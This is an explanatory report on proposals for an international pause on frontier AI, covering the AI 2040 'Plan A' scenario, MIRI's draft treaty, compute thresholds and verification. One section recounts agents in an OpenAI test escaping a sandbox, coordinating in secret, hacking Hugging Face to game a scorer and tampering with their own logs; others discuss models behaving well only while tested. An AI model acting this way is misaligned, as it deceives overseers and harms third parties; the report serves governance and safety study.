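# Proposals for an international pause, shared control and open research in frontier AI

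## What is being proposed, and why now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build nearly all of it, and no treaty limits how fast they may develop it. Some researchers, campaign groups and company leaders want states to change that. Their proposals include one or more of three measures. A pause would be an agreement to stop developing more capable AI for a limited time or until some condition is met. Shared international control would move decisions about frontier AI from companies and single states to a consortium, meaning a group of states or a body they set up. Under public research, developers would have to publish the methods, code and experiments behind their models.

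Each measure addresses a different worry. A pause would give researchers time to learn how to make the systems safe and governments time to write rules. Shared control would keep any one company or country from getting so far ahead that nobody can check it, and would reassure each state that the others are not racing in secret. Publishing research would let outsiders find dangerous practices, as well as flaws that a developer has missed or hidden. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of a company that builds secret loyalties into a model that governments and armies later depend on. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 whose recommendation is called Plan A, combines all three measures, while its rivals leave out at least one.

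### How developers make a model and run it

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, a huge set of numbers that start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. They then add rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and the weights stay fixed while it runs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so even Plan A would withhold them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* that the plan would publish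 "everything but the model weights".

Answering one question takes a model little arithmetic, but training it takes so much that only a large data centre can do it in a useful time. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. At the low end of that estimate, a single chip would have needed over 33,000 years. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers usually put them close together on fast connections. Most proposals for a verified pause start from the need for such a large site, because it is hard to conceal.

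AI capability grows in two ways, through more compute and through algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing capacity that goes into AI, and engineers count a training run's compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. More compute lets a developer train a larger model, on more data, for longer. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. The two gains multiply, so if a company gets four times as much compute and finds methods that need a third as much for the same result, its next training run matches one with twelve times the compute and the old methods.

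If a treaty froze the size of training runs, but better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run at the legal limit would match one that had needed eight times the limit at the start. A rule on chips alone therefore slows progress without stopping it. Chips also pile up while an agreement holds, creating a reserve usually called a compute overhang. Kokotajlo said in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that if a deal collapsed after some years, the parties might race again with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had.

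### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI algorithms. Researchers thought of changes, wrote the code, ran the experiments and read the results. If AI systems take over these steps, better AI will produce better methods, which will produce better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if the loop sped up with each turn. It could end in superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

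Whether the loop speeds up is an open question. Suppose the first generation that AI builds takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of generations fits within two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. But if each advance is sufficiently harder to find than the last, the intervals stay the same or lengthen, and there is no explosion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described three possible futures in June 2026: the trend stalls, which it thought unlikely; efficiency keeps rising while humans continue to set the direction; or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic placed itself on the second path.

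The laboratories' own figures show how far they have automated research. In June Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. Scientific American reported both figures and the company's caveat that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Code volume is a weak proxy for progress, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of the code had become the new constraint.

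A better measure followed in September, when Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rated the company's research tasks by how much of each the AI does. The scale, from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

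These numbers are a weaker measure of speed than they seem. If AI could almost instantly do the work that takes up a share *p* of all research time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast (Amdahl's law). That limit is about 1.35 times when *p* is 26 per cent and ten times when *p* is 90 per cent. Anthropic's 26 per cent is the share of work at a certain level of automation, not the share of time saved, so the calculation is only a guide to why the last human steps matter so much. Anthropic also measured this figure itself. It has promised to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, but it published the first set before they had started. It also has commercial reasons to look advanced. Fortune (2026) noted that the June warning came as the company, then worth almost a trillion dollars, prepared to sell shares to the public.

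OpenAI similarly claimed in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also published an estimate of how many workdays' worth of tasks its agents perform. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this estimate shows how much work the company gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

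### Loss of control and concentration of power

Loss of control is the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that people will no longer be able to correct or stop them. The mismatch between intended and actual goals is called misalignment. Engineers normally test a system, see where it fails and repair it. Kokotajlo argues in the same interview that this may not work for AI, because a capable, misaligned system could recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it no longer has to. Fast progress increases the danger because it leaves less time to study each generation of systems before it helps to build the next. In Kokotajlo's judgement, loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues.

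The worry gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Agents running on two models, one an unreleased prototype, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report and a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents had exchanged around 70,000 messages through a file-sharing system they had turned into a message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its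 agents were the intruders only on 20 July.

METR and Redwood Research concluded that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they could already produce by illegitimate means. The models also tampered with logs of their own actions for the same purpose. This is an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that its trainers did not intend. Early accounts, including *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), instead described the models as stealing the answers to the test.

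The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate and conceal without anyone asking them to, and that a leading laboratory can miss it for a week. It is weaker evidence about systems with long-term aims of their own. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, with very large budgets for reasoning, and some of their problems may have had no solution. OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine the incident, but they covered only 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents. The scale of the work also makes supervision harder. According to Raj, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August; an automatic monitor checks every action, and about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week reach a human.

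The other danger is concentration of power, in which a few people, companies or states gain control that others can no longer check. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Planned Obsolescence points out that if AI does the research, a small lead can become an overwhelming one, because whoever has the best AI systems doing research also improves fastest. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, expects that power may gather around model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. Kokotajlo argues that nuclear weapons are of little use to a president against domestic opponents, while superintelligence would be useful for nearly everything, including domestic politics.

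A policy that addresses one danger can leave the other in place. Imagine that one American and one Chinese company hold the best models, and that their governments agree to a five-year stop on training anything better. The systems get no harder to control during those years. But both companies keep their models and secret methods, sell to the whole world, and grow richer and more influential, while newcomers get no help catching up. When the pause ends, the same two firms are still in charge. Now imagine that the governments instead put both companies under a board of twenty states and set no limit on speed. No single owner can use the models as it likes. But the board may still fear a laboratory in a country that stayed outside, or a member that leaves with the weights, and so continue the race by letting the AI systems design their successors as fast as they can.

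### From an open letter to a mainstream subject

The first widely known call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no such pause followed.

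In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter and stricter appeal, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the day of its launch. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably". Unlike the earlier letter, which set a minimum term, the statement set conditions but no date, so the prohibition could last indefinitely. It did not cover weaker systems. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and later listed over 134,000. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) describes a poll, released by the institute alongside the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should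 wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. The figure deserves some caution because the institute sponsored the poll while campaigning for the prohibition.

In 2026, people within the AI industry took up the subject. A June paper from Anthropic called for a way, verifiable by outsiders, to slow or temporarily pause frontier development worldwide. Fortune described the paper as urging an industry-wide pause, which goes further than The Next Web's account. Plan A and the Hugging Face intrusion followed in July, as did a letter in which more than 1,200 AI lab employees asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown.

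The argument reached heads of government in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary records the replies in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that companies would pace themselves safely, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on independent evaluators. In early October more than two dozen academics and other researchers proposed a ten-year pause built into the chips. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that political will was possibly the hardest part, and neither Washington nor Beijing had agreed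 to slow AI by regulation.

There are now five competing positions. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow frontier development, verify each other's compliance, make the research public and let many developers catch up. Advocates of a fuller halt would stop work on more capable AI and restrict the research or chip supply that would let anyone restart it. Supporters of a single international project want states to develop frontier AI together under common control instead of running competing national projects. Others, including many of the employees who signed the July letter, want governments to build the tools for a slowdown now and decide later whether to use them. Opponents of a pause argue that it would delay the benefits of AI or give a rival the lead, and that developers can deal with the risks while they keep building.

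## A verified slowdown with public research and many developers

*AI 2040* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, though the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. It describes, year by year, a world that handles AI well from 2027 to 2040, and more than a dozen supplements cover details such as inspection and economics. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt as Kokotajlo's co-authors. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that its success encouraged the team to write another scenario.

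Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of Plan A's text, explains the story's rules in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, stressing that the account is only his own opinion. The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The scenario therefore tests whether a wise American government could succeed against realistic opponents, and it offers no evidence that the government will be wise.

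By the 2028 election in the scenario, AI is the main political issue, and the next president can choose among several plans. Plan D lets the companies race. Plan C adds safety rules, but they can delay development by only a few months because the United States must stay ahead of China. Plan B keeps the rules and tries to gain more time by sabotaging Chinese AI. As Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, talks with China fail under all three because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Under Plan A, the United States opens its own data centres to inspection, which it must do to gain years instead of months.

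### The four principles

The plan's first principle is to gain time. Governments would forbid companies to automate AI research at full speed, and progress would continue at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps repeat training runs with a different design, which will take more than a few months in total. He says companies already neglect some necessary work, such as cleaning up their training data. Some of the programming tasks they use to train models are impossible to solve honestly, so a model earns its reward only if it cheats. Companies look for such tasks and remove them, but a clean dataset is not their highest priority while they are racing.

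The next step is for companies to publish their research while keeping model weights and customers' conversations private. Outside scientists could then work on safety with full information, and each government could see whether the other side's companies were following the rules.

The third principle is to let other companies and countries catch up. This should follow from the first two, since the leaders are moving slowly and their methods are public. Kokotajlo wants this partly to prevent war. If only American companies had superintelligence, Russia's leaders, for example, might fear that it would soon find a way to counter their nuclear weapons, and might act before it did. A country that expects to reach the frontier itself has less reason to take that risk.

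Finally, the parties should be able to reverse the build-up of computing power. They would agree that if the deal collapsed, each could destroy or switch off the data centres that the other had built since signing, an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. A new race would then start from about the same amount of compute as when the deal was signed. Kokotajlo ranks the principles roughly in this order of importance. He considers the ban on an intelligence explosion so much more important than transparency that he would accept weaker transparency rules if he had to.

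### From the deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments can start by ordering all of them to supply only licensed customers, and sending inspectors to check. They trace the chips already sold using customer records and the visible size of large data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that they would find about 98.5 per cent of these. They then move the chips to declared data centres, called whitesites, where each side can monitor the other.

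Companies also stop most of their work on better algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, dates this to about 2030. Models can still become more capable after that, because training runs can still grow.

In the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable a model may be, and they raise it together. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba continue to train and sell models up to the ceiling, and people everywhere can use them. If the models at one level look unsafe, the governments can leave the ceiling where it is.

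The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. Kokotajlo chose this level because he thinks people could still control such systems, which would already be able to transform the economy. Human experts can check an AI's work on human-level tasks, but nobody could reliably check the work of a superintelligence.

The plan does not assume that these systems have good intentions. Models from other companies would monitor everything an AI does, and people would try to break the monitoring so they could fix its weaknesses. Alexander adds that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Developers would also keep using chain of thought, the written notes in which today's systems work through a problem. A more efficient design might pass information forward as numbers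 that people cannot read, and a company in a race would be tempted to use it.

With these defences in place, researchers try to make the systems honest. They vary the training, observe how the behaviour changes, and use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check whether the model is really following the concept of honesty. Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years of well-funded work could produce AI systems that sincerely try to do what people ask, though without proof that they always would. Those systems would then take over most of the alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They might design new kinds of AI with properties that mathematicians can prove, such as that a system will not deceive its users.

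Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. But he imagines a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people, who would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking each year. The real gain would be far smaller, because experiments take time however fast the researcher thinks, and people still have to decide whether to trust the results. This extra help is still a serious reason to stop at expert level rather than earlier, when the AI would be much less useful.

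Around 2040 the governments are confident enough to give aligned AI systems a final say over the most dangerous decisions. In Alexander's example, presidents still make policy, but the AI that controls the nuclear missiles refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, which Alexander says is for the sake of the story. He says that if the AI systems asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should agree. Kokotajlo likewise says the pause could continue if nobody had solved alignment by 2040.

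### Why more chips are safer than better algorithms

Between 2030 and 2040 the models improve mainly because developers have more compute. The plan deliberately relies on compute because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known, especially one that the plan has required its inventors to publish. Publication should also weaken the incentive to look for new algorithms, since companies could no longer profit from keeping their discoveries secret.

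Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI cause more misalignment than larger versions of a familiar kind. Safety methods tested on one design may fail on another, whereas running more copies of a model or training a somewhat bigger one changes less at a time. Extra chips can also make up for the compute that safety measures use. Suppose a readable chain of thought needs ten times as much compute as an unreadable alternative. A developer whose compute grows tenfold in a year or two can choose the readable one and soon be back where it was. With a fixed number of chips, the same choice would slow the developer down tenfold.

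The drawback is a very large compute overhang. Davidson estimates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold altogether. A new race could use all of it if the chips survived. He would therefore limit new data centres instead and let algorithms improve. If his version collapsed, a race would also start, but the racers would need years to build the extra compute.

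In reply, Kokotajlo called Davidson's proposal very reasonable and said he would be happy with it. Kokotajlo's version is better if governments would destroy the chips, because it can undo most of the progress made under the deal, but Davidson's is safer if they would hesitate. The choice also depends on how easily officials can police each kind of progress. They can count buildings and chips more easily than they can judge which research ideas are dangerous advances.

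### Why the delay should not last too long

Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons against a longer pause. The most important is that agreements break. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A fifty-year AI treaty would have to survive many elections and changes of leader, and whoever ended it could restart the race with alignment still unsolved.

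Hidden projects also limit how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government that concealed 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but a long enough pause would give it that time. Ordinary technology would also keep improving. Training a model that needs an enormous data centre today may one day be possible on a university department's equipment, and governments could then prevent dangerous training only with very intrusive surveillance. Alexander's last reason, which was left out of the scenario's main text, is that AI might protect people from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so once researchers have made AI safe enough, further delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

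Kokotajlo says the group's modelling put the best length for the pause close to ten years. He would extend it if alignment research were going badly, and shorten it if the research had gone well and the next American government had already promised to leave the deal. The pause can continue for as long as alignment is unsolved, but each added year gives hidden projects and political opponents more time. If alignment took forty years to solve instead of ten, Plan A would face the same dangers that its supporters see in a longer halt.

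### The Consortium and the new economy

Under Plan A, each state regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them, and every other member can see what those companies are doing. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese firm that starts work on a system able to learn continually on the job. Such a system would become skilled very quickly, and continual learning might break existing safety techniques. Because the research is public, experts elsewhere would notice at once. China's regulator could stop the work. If it refused, the United States could argue, threaten tariffs, or offer something in return for stopping. The United States would destroy China's new data centres only if it were frightened enough to accept the loss of its own.

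This makes the Consortium more like a standing negotiation than a court. Kokotajlo compares it with the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when the two governments distrusted each other but their officials worked out the details together month after month. He expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact. Both sides also make concessions in the initial bargain. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, since China can read the published methods, and in exchange secures part of its lead in compute.

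Other countries take part in the talks from the start, and most of the major ones join within a year or two. The plan most needs countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip industry. Members accept the rules in return for access to the models, a share of the wealth, and in some cases data centres on their territory. It is unclear how much say they would get. Alexander describes them as observers without a real vote. Kokotajlo leaves their powers to the negotiators and admits that the scenario skips over how the talks would go.

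The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures. The objection is strong for the ceiling, which both governments have to raise at the same time. If China thinks a new level is safe and the United States does not, the plan has no voting rule or arbitrator to settle the disagreement. Kokotajlo would answer that great powers seldom let a committee overrule them on matters of survival, so bargaining would decide anyway. That is probably true of the most serious disputes, but it is less convincing for the hundreds of smaller ones that regulators would face every year.

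In the scenario, all this happens while the economy is growing extraordinarily fast, by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. Once AI and robots can do most work, the number of workers grows as fast as factories can produce chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. Uneven economic growth could frighten governments as much as uneven AI research. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of 1.25 each year, and by a factor of more than nine over a decade.

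The members therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year. They cap the number of chips and robots and sell permits that companies can trade. Governments pay out the proceeds as a citizen's dividend to support people who have lost their jobs to AI. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in most prices. This 64-fold rise in two years shows how much the figures depend on the underlying economic model. Kokotajlo treats the growth cap as part of the scenario, not one of the plan's core principles.

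### What has to be true

The case for Plan A rests on these assumptions:

- Without a deal, superintelligence is only a few years away.
- Fast AI progress needs large data centres, which hold about 99 per cent of the useful compute.
- Inspectors can tell what the chips in a declared data centre are doing.
- Washington and Beijing both come to want a deal in time, and their successors keep it.
- People can control expert-level AI well enough to get honest alignment research out of it.
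- With that help, researchers can solve alignment within a decade or so.
- Regulators recognise dangerous research when they see it.
- Each side believes that the other would destroy its new data centres after a serious enough violation.

Whether the plan is worth its trouble depends on the first assumption. Kokotajlo thinks AI is as likely as not to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Alexander concedes that his argument for the plan would be wrong if AI were only going to produce some impressive inventions in the 2040s. If the alarm proved false, the world would still have inspections, public research and a competitive market, but the companies would have lost valuable secrets for little gain in safety.

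Kokotajlo worries most about the regulators. They might approve a system that seems aligned but is not, perhaps because a company has presented dangerous work as harmless safety research. The plan gives regulators more information and time, and gives rival companies a motive to expose each other's mistakes, but none of this guarantees good judgement. Kokotajlo reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, expect the plan to fail at about this point, before anyone has expert-level AI that sincerely tries to help. If they are right, the plan's huge force of AI researchers would never do trustworthy work, and the later stages would not happen.

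### The odds, and what Kokotajlo would change

The co-authors' estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, range from 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent, though he says other people's answers differ. Together, these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. They are guesses, as Kokotajlo says. He compares the remaining risk to Russian roulette, but recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives he has examined are worse.

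War games provide slightly more evidence. The group has run about 100, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. In around ten of them, the American and Chinese players began with an informal agreement to attempt something like Plan A. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, these games went much better on average than the rest. One failure supports the principle of public research. Players limited compute but didn't open up the research, so few people could work with the models and alignment barely advanced. After a couple of years, a new American government lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. Around ten games run by the plan's supporters cannot establish how likely these outcomes are, especially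 since the games began after the hardest political step, reaching an agreement. They are more useful for finding ways the plan can fail.

In the scenario, the United States waits for a deal with China before it regulates seriously. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He credits feedback from several people for this change, and agrees with part of a critique by Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry does. An American president who had already accepted sacrifices at home would be more believable to China. Early rules would also offer some protection if AI research sped up during the negotiations.

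Kokotajlo suggests, as a possible first rule, that frontier companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half, so the rule would cut their compute by 60 per cent. He guesses that AI progress would slow by a quarter or a half. He thinks China might catch up a little, but not much, because its developers copy many of their advances from American ones. He stresses that he has not worked this out in detail. How much China would slow down is especially uncertain, since slower American progress might push Chinese companies to do more of their own research.

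He would add a law that lets the US government stop an intelligence explosion, with the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress to check the president's use of that power. He prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown largely because he guesses that governments would find Plan A easier to agree on and maintain. He said he might support a shutdown instead if it proved more feasible and more stable.

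## A halt that also limits research or chips

Plan A lets AI improve until it matches human experts, then relies on those systems to help make superintelligence safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants development to stop well before that point and resume only when it can continue without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this position into a draft treaty.

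They take up an argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would cause human extinction. Their case for a halt would still hold if the estimated risk of extinction were much lower. They report that many experts put it at around 10 per cent, and argue that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in nuclear power.

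The halt has to be international because a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

The halt has to be long because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk and still be too short, and leaders who had prepared for a long halt could end it early. Scher and colleagues doubt that expert-level AI could shorten the halt by doing alignment research, as Plan A intends. The first such systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be dangerous to build. People would also have to align the early systems first or get useful work out of unaligned ones, and the team considers both unlikely. Nobody can test who is right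 until expert-level systems exist, and MIRI opposes building them to find out.

### An off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), published six months before the draft treaty, distinguishes the ability to halt from the decision to halt. Barnett and Scher call the ability an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments stop dangerous AI work on demand. Governments would need to know where the chips are, monitor their use, and have an emergency plan. Barnett and Scher think even people who oppose a halt should want this infrastructure, because it would also help against misuse by terrorists and others.

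The controls needed for a halt depend on when governments impose it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes limits on training, on post-training (the further training of a finished model) and on inference (running a model). If no dangerous model exists yet, limits on training may be enough. Once one exists, governments must also control who runs it and for what purpose, and so supervise far more of the world's computing.

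If governments wait, they could also lose the option to restrain AI at all. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how this could happen, rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, the spread of training across many sites as difficult to undo, and the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to undo. The problems also compound. If officials lose track of existing chips, better algorithms and scattered training become more dangerous because more unmonitored hardware is available.

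Barnett and Scher compared an Off Switch followed by a halt with three alternatives. They rated this path's risks of losing control, misuse and war as low, and its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium. They rated a race by a single American national project as high on every risk except misuse. These ratings are their own judgements, and they concede that their preferred path is hard to implement and "not a complete strategy". The Off Switch is also less neutral than its name suggests, because rivals would have to reveal their chips before either had agreed to stop, and whoever controlled the switch could threaten to use it for other purposes.

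### The draft agreement, article by article

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to permit work that brings it materially closer. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty's first article only forbids nuclear states to share their weapons or help others get them. The draft goes further because a superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and someone might create it by accident. Members also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders, and to deny non-members the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

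Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the article treats any unauthorised development beyond the legal limits as an attempt to build it. The limits themselves are numbers that inspectors can check:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
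| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

Article IV bans the largest training runs. The limit for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, is ten times lower. This makes sense because such a model may already have most of the capability it needs to be dangerous. Developers cannot get under a limit by switching to less precise arithmetic, since the rules count every operation at least once.

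Scher and colleagues set the main limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be disastrous. They also expect algorithms to have improved by the time an agreement takes effect, so a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a better model than it did in 2025. Some openly available models had already exceeded the limit by then. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much training compute and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. If the 100,000 chips in Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra were only as fast as an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, and ran for four months at 40 per cent of their top speed, Astra took roughly 400 times the limit.

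The limit on cluster size helps enforce the ban on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, the chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. But they could pass the 10²² threshold in about a week, so the limit helps enforce the outright ban much more than the requirement for approval. To stop developers from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips together if they share a building, have very fast connections or work on the same task.

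Under Article V, larger clusters move into monitored facilities. Police and intelligence agencies look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips and waiting for them to outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

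Article III sets up the bodies that run the halt. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of a technical body beneath it. That body's director-general can change the thresholds at once if inaction would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Unlike Plan A, the halt therefore has a rule for what happens when the two powers disagree, which is that the existing terms stay in place. But a fixed training limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, so deadlock favours whichever country wants progress to continue.

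### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, though they write that this is normally a bad idea. They argue that compute limits alone would fail if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, as they say it has. Dangerous training might eventually be possible on home computers, which governments could hardly monitor and, in the team's view, should not. A breakthrough could make this possible sooner and without warning, and a new approach to AI might need little compute from the start.

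Article VIII therefore defines which research is restricted, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish such research. The restrictions cover work on more capable general AI and work that would make violations harder to detect. Researchers could still improve specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The draft would also let governments extend the ban to other kinds of AI if those started to look like a route to superintelligence.

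Article IX covers compliance checks. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on where they work. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that remain legal. Those runs could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

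Counting researchers becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automatic classifiers on all prompts, responses and tool use to detect forbidden research. This could work only on monitored chips. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that no forbidden research was taking place. They would also be screening the private conversations of everyone who uses AI, which is much more intrusive than interviewing some specialists.

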